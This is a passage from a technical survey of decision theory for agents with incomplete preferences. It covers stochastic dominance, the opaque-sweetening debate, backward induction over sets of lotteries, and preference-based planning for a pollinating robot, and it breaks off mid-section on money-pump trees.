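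Why should an agent care about stochastic dominance if the better lottery can still turn out worse on the day? Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, derives the test from two assumptions. One is that two options with the same lottery are equally good, which he calls Stochasticism. The other is ordinary dominance, scenario by scenario. He proves that, for lotteries like these, L dominates M exactly when we can line up their outcomes so that L's is always at least as good and sometimes better. For the mixture and KX, one way to do this is:

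| Probability | Mixture | KX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B | B |
| 0.3 | A+ | A |
| 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.1 | A+ | A+ |

These scenarios describe two imaginary gambles with the same lotteries as the mixture and KX, and the first gamble statewise dominates the second. If options with equal lotteries are equally good, the mixture must also be better than KX, and KH and HK must be equally good.

The definition uses sets of outcomes because the usual one, which looks only at the probability of getting something at least as good as a particular outcome, can wrongly find dominance when some outcomes are incomparable. In Russell's example, Inga wants good coffee and a quiet place to write, and she cannot compare having only the coffee with having only the quiet. The first café gives her both with probability 2/3 and neither with probability 1/3. The second gives her both, only the coffee or only the quiet,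 with probability 1/3 each. The chance of an outcome at least as good as "only coffee" is 2/3 at each café, and the same is true of "only quiet". The first café has the better chance of both, so it dominates by the usual definition. But Inga is certain to get at least one of the things she wants at the second café, and she may well prefer it if getting neither would ruin her day. The definition with sets avoids the mistake because it also tests the upward-closed set {only coffee, only quiet, both}, which has probability 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second.

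In the pizza problem, stochastic dominance can also be explained simply using utility functions. As before, a lottery is worth *p* + *qb*, where *p* is the chance of pepperoni, *q* the chance of anchovy and *b* the value of anchovy. If *b* could be any number, one lottery could be better than another for every *b* only if it had the same *q* and a higher *p*. Stochastic dominance therefore uses only the ranking of pizzas.

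A modeller who knows more about the agent can rule out more strategies. *b* is −1 for Wentworth and 2 for Lorell. KK is worth 0 to both, while XK is worth 0.3 to Wentworth and 0.6 to Lorell. Both therefore prefer XK to KK, although stochastic dominance does not rank the two. They also both prefer XX to KX, so they can rule out KX without a mixture.

### Never worse, sometimes better

A looser test goes back to the scenarios but lets incomparable results pass. One strategy beats another if its result is never worse and is better in at least one scenario. Thornley calls this statewise pseudodominance, and Doody calls it predominance. It gives very different results in the pizza problem:

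| Strategy | Stochastically dominated by | Never worse, sometimes better |
|---|---|---|
| KK | – | KX, HX, XK, XH, XX |
| KH | XX | XK, XH, XX |
| KX | 0.8 XX + 0.2 KK | XH, XX |
| HK | XX | KX, HX, XX |
| HH | – | – |
| HX | – | – |
| XK | – | HX, XX |
| XH | – | – |
| XX | – | – |

The looser test rules out every strategy that ever keeps the mushroom. An agent that plans to swap twice ends up with pepperoni if the second trader comes and anchovy if he doesn't, and anchovy is no worse than mushroom. The agent must therefore swap even after a blank board, when the second trader comes only one time in five. It would still have to swap if he came one time in a million, because the test ignores probabilities. The test also favours HX over XK, although HX gives pepperoni only a quarter as often. Wentworth, who likes anchovy least of the three, values HX at −0.8 and XK at 0.3.

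Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, defended this kind of test against Thornley in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. Gillen treated chance as a random seed, like the number that fixes all the random events in a computer simulation, so that a strategy and a seed together determine an outcome. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well on every seed and better on some. He counted incomparable outcomes as meeting the "at least as well" condition, so he concluded that an agent follows a dominated strategy if it keeps A when the other branch might have led to A+.

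Gillen wanted everything to follow from the ranking of final outcomes. He objected to Thornley's definition, under which a strategy is dominated if some other strategy leads to a lottery the agent prefers. Gillen thought this added new preferences about chance nodes, and that an agent free to have any preferences about chance nodes could do anything. Thornley replied that a strategy that passes through a chance node leads to a lottery, so comparing strategies requires comparing lotteries. An agent can base its preferences between lotteries on the final outcomes and their probabilities without caring about the chance nodes themselves.

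Thornley agreed that a capable agent would avoid statewise dominated lotteries, because otherwise it would be "shooting itself in the foot". One of his two reasons for rejecting the looser test was that an option it rules out can still be better in some scenarios, in a way the agent cares about. For example, the person choosing between accountancy and music could reasonably have no preference between accountancy and a lottery that usually leads to music and occasionally to accountancy with a raise. Gillen answered that any agent with finite precision has small gaps like this, and that a more precise version of the agent would do better by its own standards. But this assumes that there is a correct way to fill the gap, and Thornley pointed out that for some agents there may not be one.

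Thornley's other reason was that the looser test produces cycles. Let a plus or a minus mark a slightly better or worse version of a prize, and suppose that these small changes never make an A comparable with a B. Here is his cycle, with a fair coin as the source of chance:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Option 1 beats option 2, because on heads B is better than B−, and on tails B is incomparable with A+. Option 2 beats option 3 on tails, and option 3 beats option 4 on heads. Option 4 beats option 1, because on tails B+ is better than B, and on heads A− is incomparable with B. An agent that followed the test would therefore have circular preferences.

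The table uses the same coin toss throughout, although Gillen suspected that Thornley had changed the states of the world between comparisons. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a cycle that needs only three prizes, ranked like the three pizzas. In three equally likely states, the first gamble gives A+, B, A, the second gives A, A+, B, and the third gives B, A, A+. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, even though each gamble gives every prize with probability one third.

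Gillen then tried another argument, in which the agent first decides whether to fill the gap between A and B. He thought that filling it was statewise better, but realised that this was true only by the looser test. He repaired the argument by keeping the probability of B fixed. Suppose the second trader is certain to come, and the agent accepts the first swap half the time and, after accepting, takes pepperoni half the time. It gets mushroom with probability 0.5, and anchovy and pepperoni with probability 0.25 each. If it instead always accepted the first swap and took pepperoni three-quarters of the time, it would still get anchovy with probability 0.25, but pepperoni with probability 0.75. The new lottery stochastically dominates the old one, so the repaired argument does not depend on the looser test.

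But this works only against an agent that sometimes keeps its mushroom when it could get pepperoni for certain. Thornley had proposed a rule called Caprice, under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by some. Gillen later realised that he had misread the rule and that an agent following it would never keep the mushroom in this situation. He now understood the rule as choosing a best strategy at the start and sticking to it. He concluded that such an agent could not be led through trades to a sure loss and had no reason to change its preferences, though he was only about 80% sure of his new understanding.

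### A dollar in one of two boxes

Stochastic dominance has its own critics. The case they use comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. Suppose that an agent cannot compare a mushroom pizza with an anchovy pizza, and that adding a dollar to either makes no difference to this. Someone tosses a coin to decide which pizza goes in the left of two closed boxes and which in the right, then puts a dollar in the right box where the agent can see it:

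| | Mushroom in the right box (0.5) | Anchovy in the right box (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | Mushroom and $1 | Anchovy and $1 |
| Take the left box | Anchovy | Mushroom |

This case, which philosophers call "opaque sweetening", raises the question of whether the agent must take the right box. The two boxes' results are incomparable in both scenarios, so neither box beats the other by statewise dominance or by the looser test. But the right box stochastically dominates the left, because each box has an even chance of containing either pizza and only the right box adds a dollar.

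Hare describes the case as one where decision theorists must choose between two views. One view allows the agent to take the left box. Hare supports it by noting that, whichever way the coin had landed, the agent would have no preference if it could see inside both boxes. It seems reasonable for the agent to defer to its better-informed self. The other view requires the right box, because the dollar is a reason to take it and the agent knows of no reason to take the left. Hare also compares the case with a single closed box that holds one of the two pizzas, which the agent can take with or without a dollar. The agent clearly must take the dollar there, and the lotteries are the same as in the two-box case.

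Hare leans towards the right box and develops a theory called prospectism, on which a choice is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under some completion of the agent's preferences. Let *u* be a utility function for any completion. The right box's expected utility minus the left's is

½[*u*(mushroom and $1) − *u*(mushroom)] + ½[*u*(anchovy and $1) − *u*(anchovy)]

Both brackets are positive, however *u* compares mushroom with anchovy, because the agent always prefers to have the dollar. So under prospectism the agent must take the right box.

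Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it violates a principle they call Competitiveness, under which choosing a competitive option is always permissible. An option is competitive if, in every scenario, its result is no worse than any alternative's. Both boxes are competitive, so the agent may take either.

They also argue that Hare's appeal to reasons can favour the wrong choice. Suppose a charity offers someone whose house has burnt down a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, with a coin toss deciding which goes where. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the casual voucher is in the left-hand box, the charity adds a suit to both boxes. The person would much rather have casual clothes and a suit than any result that includes the suit-shop voucher, and only the left-hand box offers a good chance of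 that combination. But counting reasons item by item would favour the right-hand box, because each box has the same chance of containing each voucher and a suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar. This objection does not apply to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes and does not favour the right-hand box here.

Their other objection is that prospectism depends too heavily on exactly even odds. Suppose that mushroom goes in the right box only if a die lands on six. The right box then probably contains anchovy, and the left box mushroom. Under prospectism the agent may take either box, although the dollar is still there. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the boxes either, because they no longer have the same chances of each kind of pizza. This is less strange than it sounds, since the agent is now choosing mainly between probable anchovy and probable mushroom. But a coin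 that puts mushroom in the right box 51% of the time would also break the dominance.

A modeller who knows the range of the agent's utility functions can avoid this sensitivity. With the 51% coin, the right box is still better under every function if the dollar is always worth more than one-fiftieth of the difference in value between the two pizzas. Prospectism cannot avoid the sensitivity because it allows every completion, however extreme.

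Competitiveness only makes an option permissible, but Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, that an agent must choose a competitive option if there is one. Under this principle, the agent in the pizza problem could never keep its mushroom, because the competitive strategies are HH, HX, XH and XX. Doody objects that the principle could make an option compulsory because it has a minute chance of being slightly better, even if its result is almost certain to be incomparable with the alternative. The stronger principle also leads to the same cycles as the looser test when the agent compares options two at a time.

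Doody defends a weaker principle, that an option is permissible if it is never worse and sometimes better than every alternative. Prospectism violates even this. Suppose the agent can pay 10 cents for the box with the dollar, or roll a die for free and get that box on five faces and the other box on the sixth. Five times in six, rolling gives the same pizza as paying and saves 10 cents. Otherwise it gives the other pizza, which is incomparable, so the principle permits rolling. But rolling has a one-in-six chance of missing out on the dollar, which costs about 17 cents on average. If small sums are worth their face value, paying has the higher expected utility under every completion, so prospectism requires the agent to pay.

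This case counts against maximising expected utility over a set of utility functions, but not against stochastic dominance. Neither option dominates the other, because paying gives a better chance of getting mushroom and at least 90 cents, while rolling gives a better chance of getting mushroom and a full dollar. Someone could therefore accept stochastic dominance and still agree with Doody that rolling is permissible.

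### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson defend taking the right box. Their target is a principle they call Statewise Maximality, which is close to Competitiveness but concerns preferences. If the agent may lack a preference for one gamble's result over another's in every state, then it may lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. (Their definition of stochastic dominance uses single outcomes as thresholds, as in the version that Russell corrects, but both versions favour the right box.)

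One argument is that the agent may defer to its better-informed self. Suppose one gamble on a coin toss gives a better prize on heads and a worse one on tails, and a second gamble does the reverse. The agent knows that it will prefer one gamble or the other once the coin has landed, but it should still be indifferent beforehand. So it cannot always adopt an attitude just because it knows it will have that attitude later. Anyone defending the argument would have to explain why lacking a preference is different.

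Another argument for Statewise Maximality is that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, so an agent has no reason to prefer the right box if it knows that the box will not give it an outcome it prefers. Francis and Gustafsson reply that treating incomparable results as neutral leads to their three-gamble cycle. They think the agent should look at what makes the outcomes good. Suppose one prize is a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and the other is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Each box gives an even chance of either career, so the boxes are equally good for fulfilment. The right box pays a dollar more on average, so it is better overall. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, the principle that Lederman used against sets of utility functions, on similar grounds.

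Their main argument is more formal and does not depend on dividing outcomes into separate goods. Cheese is the worst pizza for both Wentworth and Lorell, so no question of incomparability arises between cheese and mushroom or between cheese and anchovy. It should therefore not matter to the pair which of two equally likely states gives cheese and which gives the other pizza. Now consider four gambles:

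| Gamble | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| G2 | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| G3 | Anchovy | Cheese | Mushroom |
| G4 | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |

From each row to the next, cheese swaps with one other pizza, and the remaining state keeps its result. By the Sure-Thing Principle, the agent can ignore a state in which two gambles give the same result. It should therefore be indifferent between G1 and G2, between G2 and G3, and between G3 and G4. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give cheese in state 3, which the agent can also ignore, leaving mushroom in state 1 and anchovy in state 2, or the reverse. The agent should therefore be indifferent about which state gives which pizza, even though it cannot compare mushroom with anchovy.

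This settles the case of the two boxes. Swapping the pizzas in the left box between heads and tails makes it neither better nor worse. After the swap, the right box gives the same pizza as the left box plus a dollar on both heads and tails, so the right box is better.

Anyone who wants to allow taking the left box must reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the assumption about cheese. Francis and Gustafsson argue that rejecting the assumption about cheese would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. The Sure-Thing Principle is easier to doubt because it is closely related to the Independence axiom, which fails in Lederman's alternative theory. But that theory still satisfies stochastic dominance, so rejecting Independence is not in itself a reason to take the left box.

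### Choosing a test

Statewise dominance is the safest test to apply first. The modeller needs to know the possible scenarios but not their probabilities, and the agent's choice must not affect which scenario occurs. But the test often rules out no strategies, as in the pizza problem.

If the probabilities are known and the agent cares only about what it ends up with, stochastic dominance over upward-closed sets is the best general test. It assumes that options with the same lottery are equally good, so the outcomes must already include any regret that matters to the agent. The modeller also has to decide whether the agent can randomise, because KX is not ruled out if the agent can't.

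A modeller who also knows the agent's preferences between lotteries can use them to rule out more strategies. Doing so usually relies on a set of utility functions, and therefore on Independence. It also brings back cases like Doody's, in which the agent must pay for something that never turns out better than the free alternative.

The looser test is a poor way to determine what an agent must do, because it ignores probabilities and its rankings can be cyclic. It is more plausible as a test of what an agent may do, as in Competitiveness. The pizza problem doesn't help us choose between Competitiveness and stochastic dominance, because the strategies that stochastic dominance rules out (KH, HK and KX) are also not competitive.

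The choice of test matters most for an agent that always keeps its mushroom. Its strategy, KK, is dominated under the looser test but not under statewise or stochastic dominance. If the agent has Wentworth and Lorell's preferences between lotteries, XK is better than KK. Anyone who argues that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies therefore has to specify which test they are using, and whether they assume anything about the agent beyond its ranking of outcomes.

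## Computing the undominated strategies

The simplest way to find the undominated strategies is to list every strategy, work out its lottery, and delete each one that another strategy dominates. For the nine strategies in the pizza problem, this takes at most 36 comparisons. If the agent can randomise, the modeller must also test each strategy against mixtures of the others. Each test is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For KX, the programme finds the mixture that gives pepperoni (A+) most often while still giving anchovy (B) with probability 0.4. This mixture is XX with probability 0.75 and XK with probability 0.25, and it gives pepperoni with probability 0.475, compared with 0.1 for KX.

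The list of strategies soon becomes too long. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, note that if every path contains at least *n* decisions, there are at least 2ⁿ strategies, and often many more. Observations increase the number because a strategy needs a response to each one. In the problem where every round brings an offer with one of five random toppings, if we ignore differences in situations that the agent never reaches, one round has 2⁵ = 32 strategies, two rounds have 2³⁰ (about a billion) and three rounds have 2¹⁵⁵.

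### Working backwards with sets

An agent that maximises expected reward can avoid the list by working backwards from the last decision. Sabbadin (1999) gives the usual equation for a problem with hidden state:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + Σₒ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *V*(*b*ₐₒ) ]

*V*(*b*) is the most reward the agent can expect from belief *b* onwards, *r*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward of action *a*, and *b*ₐₒ is the updated belief after taking *a* and observing *o*. The modeller solves the last step first, then uses the result to solve the step before, and so on. At each step, one number summarises everything the agent could do later.

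An agent with gaps in its ranking has no such number, so the modeller carries back a set of lotteries instead:

*W*(*b*) = undominated members of ⋃ₐ Σₒ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *W*(*b*ₐₒ)

Here the sum means that the modeller picks one lottery from each observation's set, averages the picks weighted by the probabilities of the observations, and repeats this for every possible combination of picks. The union collects the resulting lotteries for all actions, and the dominance test then removes the dominated ones. Once the problem has ended, the set contains only the final outcome. Huntley and Troffaes adapted this approach from *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, by Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho. *An axiomatic framework for influence diagram computation with partially ordered preferences* (Wilson and Marinescu, 2020) gives a similar method for influence diagrams, which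 are compact graphs of decisions and chance events. Its algorithm eliminates one variable at a time and returns the set of maximal expected utilities.

The pizza calculation below uses Wentworth's and Lorell's values for lotteries. As before, mushroom is worth 0 and pepperoni 1 to both, while anchovy is worth −1 to Wentworth and 2 to Lorell.

| Where the agent is | Option | Wentworth | Lorell | Result |
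|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second trader present (I3, I4) | Keep anchovy | −1 | 2 | stays |
| | Take pepperoni | 1 | 1 | stays |
| After a notice (I1) | K | 0 | 0 | X is better |
| | H | −1 | 2 | stays |
| | X | 0.6 | 1.2 | stays |
| After a blank board (I2) | K | 0 | 0 | stays |
| | H | −1 | 2 | stays |
| | X | −0.6 | 1.8 | stays |

After a notice, X gives pepperoni with probability 0.8 and anchovy with probability 0.2. X is worth more than mushroom to both of them, so the modeller can drop K there. This removes KK, KH and KX without comparing them with other complete strategies. Two options remain after a notice and three after a blank board, leaving six strategies. XX, worth 0 and 1.5, then dominates HK, worth −0.5 and 1. The undominated strategies are therefore HH, HX, XH, XX and XK, the same five that full enumeration finds. The recursion needs at most 23 comparisons instead of 36.

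How much the recursion saves depends on how many comparisons the agent can make. If the modeller knows only the ranking of pizzas and uses stochastic dominance, the recursion removes nothing at I1 or I2 because K, H and X give anchovy with different probabilities, so all nine strategies reach the final comparison.

The agent has the same belief at I3 and I4, so the modeller needs to calculate the set {anchovy, pepperoni} only once. The agent can still pick anchovy from this set after a notice and pepperoni after a blank board, as in HX. Carrying sets therefore avoids the problem that arose when strategies depended only on the belief. But an agent that follows HX must remember which pick it made, since it can no longer infer from its belief whether there was a notice.

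Gaps can also come from vague beliefs. In Huntley and Troffaes's main example, a walker decides whether to take a waterproof, and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. With exact probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility. They then suppose a 10% chance that the weather follows some other, completely unknown distribution. Of the four strategies that involve buying the newspaper, the recursion keeps only the one that follows the forecast. The walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58 and should not if it costs more than 1.58. In between, buying it and following the forecast is undominated, but so is not buying it, whether or not the walker takes the waterproof.

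### When the recursion is valid

Working backwards is safe only if an option that the test rejects at a later point could not have been part of an undominated strategy. Huntley and Troffaes prove that the recursion matches full enumeration in every tree exactly when the test meets four conditions:

- Removing rejected options from a list does not change which of the others the test rejects.
- If the test rejects an option from a list, it also rejects that option from any longer list that includes the first one.
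- If the test rejects an option after some observation, it also rejects any strategy containing that option when the alternatives differ only in what the agent does after that observation.
- The test treats two options alike if they give the same results in every case that is still possible. (The exact condition is slightly weaker.)

Any test based on a transitive strict preference meets the first two conditions. The third condition is a form of Independence. Stochastic dominance meets it because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks every difference between their probabilities by the same factor. Unanimity among a set of utility functions meets it for a similar reason. Lederman's alternative theory gives up Independence, so the test used by an agent that follows it may fail the third condition.

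The looser test from the previous section ("never worse, sometimes better") does not meet the first condition. By that test, HX beats XK and XK beats KH, but HX does not beat KH. If all three are on the list, only HX survives. If the modeller has already deleted XK, KH survives too, so the result depends on the order of deletion.

Interval dominance violates the third condition. Under it, one option beats another only if its lowest value under any of the utility functions is above the other's highest. After a notice, X is worth between 0.6 and 1.2 and K is worth 0, so X beats K. But if the agent follows H after a blank board, XH is worth between −0.2 and 1.6 and KH between −0.5 and 1, so the ranges overlap and XH does not beat KH. Working backwards therefore deletes KH, which full enumeration by the same test would keep. In Huntley and Troffaes's setting, where the ranges come from uncertain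 probabilities, this mistake is harmless if interval dominance is only a quick first filter, because it never deletes a strategy that their stricter test would keep.

Choosing the option with the best worst case can go more seriously wrong, because the recursion may return a single strategy whose worst case is worse than that of another available strategy.

A stronger condition, subtree perfectness, matters more for carrying out a strategy than for finding one. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary for the recursion to work.

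### The Direct Preference Process

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study whether an agent can work backwards without any numerical reward. Their motivation is that developers train language models and other systems on people's comparisons between outcomes. Earlier guarantees for such training assumed that a reward function generated the comparisons and that the agent could see the full state.

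Their Direct Preference Process has five parts: a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions, a number of steps *T*, an environment and a preference relation. The environment gives the probability of each observation, which may depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The preference relation compares lotteries over complete records of observations and actions. A strategy is optimal if, after every record that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other strategy would lead to from there.

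Colaço Carr and colleagues show by example that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries does not guarantee an optimal strategy. An agent sees a blue light, goes left or right, sees a light that is blue or red with equal probability, and goes left or right again. If a lottery makes it certain that the record begins "blue, left, blue", the agent wants to go right as often as possible. Otherwise, it wants to go right as rarely as possible. At the start, no strategy can make the second light certain to be blue, so the best plan is never to go right. But once the agent has gone left and seen a second blue light, going right is better, so no strategy is best at both points.

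The missing condition is consistency, which requires that if L is at least as good as M, then mixing L with a third lottery N is at least as good as mixing M with N in the same proportions. Independence also requires the converse, so consistency is weaker. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal strategy that does not randomise. The agent can also check a strategy one step at a time. The strategy is optimal if there is no possible record after which changing one action and then returning to the strategy would lead to a better lottery.

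The proof does not need continuity, so it covers preferences that no reward function can express. Suppose an agent wants the highest chance of pepperoni, however small the difference, and uses the chance of mushroom only to break ties. It can still find XX by working backwards. An agent that ranks any chance of a disaster below no chance at all can also work backwards. The usual equation for maximising expected reward is a special case of this result. But standard planning methods use Markov rewards, which, according to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), can represent an agent's preferences between strategies only if those preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a fifth about how the agent treats delay.

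The theorem does not cover incomplete rankings. Under its definition of optimality, the pizza agent has no optimal strategy, because when the second trader is present, neither anchovy nor pepperoni is at least as good as the other. The agent can still work backwards, but at each step it has to keep a set of undominated strategies instead of a single optimal one.

### Planning with partially ordered goals

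The most developed planner for partial orders under chance comes from robotics. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, use the example of a robot bee that pollinates a garden for its owner, Bob. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

- *p*₁: the bee pollinates the tulips first and then at least one other type of flower.
- *p*₂: it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
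- *p*₃: it pollinates only tulips.
- *p*₄: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

He likes *p*₁ best and *p*₄ least, and cannot compare *p*₂ with *p*₃. A preference graph represents this with a node for each outcome and arrows pointing to better outcomes.

Bob's outcomes depend on the order of events, which the bee's final position does not reveal. The planner therefore writes each goal as a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually", and turns each formula into a small automaton. An automaton reads events one at a time and changes state to track whether the goal is satisfied. The planner combines these automata into a single one that runs them side by side, then groups its states by only the most preferred of the goals they satisfy. In the garden, six states are enough, three of which count as *p*₄.

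The planner next forms the product of the automaton and the Markov decision process that describes the garden. Each product state pairs a garden state with an automaton state, so it determines which outcome the bee would get if it stopped there. The product has 36,649 states, compared with 10,460 in the original process, and building both takes about five seconds.

The last step is to turn a ranking of outcomes into a ranking of strategies. The planner offers three stochastic orders, which differ in the sets of outcomes whose probabilities they compare:

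| Order | Sets it compares | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every upward-closed set | {*p*₁}, {*p*₁, *p*₂}, {*p*₁, *p*₃}, {*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃} |
| Weak | Everything at least as good as a given outcome | {*p*₁}, {*p*₁, *p*₂}, {*p*₁, *p*₃} |
| Weak* | Everything except a given outcome and those below it | {*p*₁, *p*₂}, {*p*₁, *p*₃}, {*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃} |

The strong order is the version of stochastic dominance that Russell defends, and the weak order is the version that he corrects. All three agree in the pizza problem, but they can disagree in the garden. Rahmani and colleagues compare two lotteries over four outcomes ranked like Bob's:

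| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two lotteries have equal chances of {*p*₁, *p*₂} and of {*p*₁, *p*₃}. M dominates L under the weak order because only M can give the best outcome, but L dominates M under the weak* order because L is less likely to give the worst. Neither dominates the other under the strong order, which takes both differences into account. A modeller who wants to rule out a strategy only when the ranking itself makes it worse should use the strong order, although it usually leaves more strategies undominated.

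Maximising the probability of ending in each set becomes a separate objective. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other strategy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal strategy is undominated under the chosen order, so any software for problems with several objectives can be used to find undominated strategies.

In their experiment, the bee has enough battery for 12 steps, has to hide when a bird enters its cell, and cannot pollinate in the rain. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order and, for each set, found the strategy with the highest weighted sum of the objectives. No strategy in the sample dominated another. Here are four of the results for the weak order:

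| Weights on {*p*₁}, {*p*₁, *p*₂}, {*p*₁, *p*₃} | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.357 | 0.432 | 0.010 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |

The chance of *p*₁ stays below a quarter whatever the weights, because *p*₁ takes at least 12 steps and any delay makes it impossible. The weights mostly determine whether the strategy favours *p*₂ or *p*₃, which Bob declined to compare. That choice also depends on how reliably the bee moves. With equal weights and reliable movement, the bee achieves *p*₃ with probability 0.699 and *p*₂ with probability 0.053. If each move reaches the intended cell only 70% of the time, these probabilities become 0.120 and 0.821.

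Weighted sums can also miss undominated strategies. In the pizza problem, suppose we maximise a weighted average of Wentworth's and Lorell's values. The best strategy is HH if Wentworth's weight is below 1/3, XX if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and XK if it is higher. Neither HX nor XH is ever the only best strategy, because each gives the same lottery as a mixture of HH and XX. An agent that can randomise loses nothing by missing them, but one that cannot would be left without two of its five undominated strategies.

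Rahmani and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to compute every Pareto-optimal strategy. Recent work reduces this difficulty when randomising is allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, the achievable results form a solid with flat faces, and the Pareto-optimal results lie on part of its surface. For two objectives, *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the strategies at the corners and mixes them to obtain the rest.

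### Adding hidden state to the planner

The garden planner assumes full observation, so the bee always knows where the bird is and whether it is raining. There still seems to be no version for hidden state. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead learns the preference automaton from a person's choices, while *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) add other players.

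The extension is simple in principle but takes a lot of computation. The modeller combines the automaton with a POMDP instead of a fully observed process, so the agent's belief covers the states of the product. If the bee could not tell whether it had pollinated a tulip, it would be unsure of the automaton's state as well as the garden's. The probability of each objective is still an average over the belief, so the recursion over sets applies.

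### The cost of hidden state

With perfect recall, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the POMDP it comes from. Sabbadin describes solving a POMDP through its beliefs as PSPACE-complete. This result holds for a finite horizon, where the number of steps is fixed in advance and is no larger than the model. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. It includes NP and is probably larger.

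With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Badings and colleagues contrast this with fully observed problems, where an algorithm can find in polynomial time the best strategy for expected reward or for reaching a goal. If rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at each step, the modeller can still approximate the best value as closely as desired by cutting the problem off after enough steps.

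When outcomes are only partially ranked, the set of undominated strategies may also be too large to write down. Suppose chance picks one of *n* situations, with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, and the agent chooses between anchovy and pepperoni in each. All 2ⁿ strategies then give anchovy with different probabilities, so none dominates another. With 30 situations, the undominated set has more than a billion members. If the agent can randomise, "always anchovy" and "always pepperoni" are enough to describe the set, since every other lottery is a mixture of these two.

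Sabbadin simplifies the beliefs by replacing probabilities with a finite scale of plausibility. The number of possible beliefs is then finite, although it can be exponentially larger than the number of states. The model places outcomes on the same scale, so it assumes a complete ranking and cannot represent the pizza agent.

Another approach is to fix the amount of memory the agent has. Badings and colleagues note that this makes the problem decidable, but that the best such strategy may be worse than the best overall. Even with no memory, finding the best randomised strategy is NP-hard. Randomising can partly replace memory. In their example, two states look the same to the agent but require different actions to reach the goal. An agent that always takes the same action in these states can get stuck, while one that chooses at random each time will eventually reach the goal.

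For complete and consistent rankings, Colaço Carr and colleagues give an exact test of whether an agent with limited memory can still act optimally. It can if and only if, for each group of same-length records that look the same to the agent, there is an action that is optimal for every record in the group. A sufficient condition is easier to check in practice. It requires that what the agent remembers is enough to predict the next observation and to update its memory, and that its preferences depend only on how often it takes each action in each remembered situation.

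With an incomplete ranking, limiting memory can also make a poor strategy look undominated. A pizza agent that forgets the board can follow only KK, HH or XX. Under Wentworth and Lorell's trading rule, which requires both of them to gain, none of these beats another, because Wentworth is indifferent between KK and XX. Both would prefer XK to KK, but only an agent that remembers the board can follow XK.

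## Choosing an undominated strategy and carrying it out

With Wentworth and Lorell's values for the pizzas, the agent that checks the board has five undominated strategies and does not prefer any of them to the others, so it can pick one by any method, such as drawing lots. Carrying out the strategy is harder, because the agent acts one decision at a time and may see several actions at each decision that it has no reason to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

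### Two ways to lose

In both of the following trees, the agent holds a mushroom pizza (A) and can swap it for anchovy (B). If it swaps, a second trader is certain to come. He offers a mushroom pizza with a slice missing (A−) in the single-souring tree and pepperoni (A+) in the single-sweetening tree. The agent knows all of this in advance.

```
Single-souring tree          Single-sweetening tree

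keep → A                     keep → A
swap → keep → B              swap → keep → B
       swap → A−                    swap → A+
```

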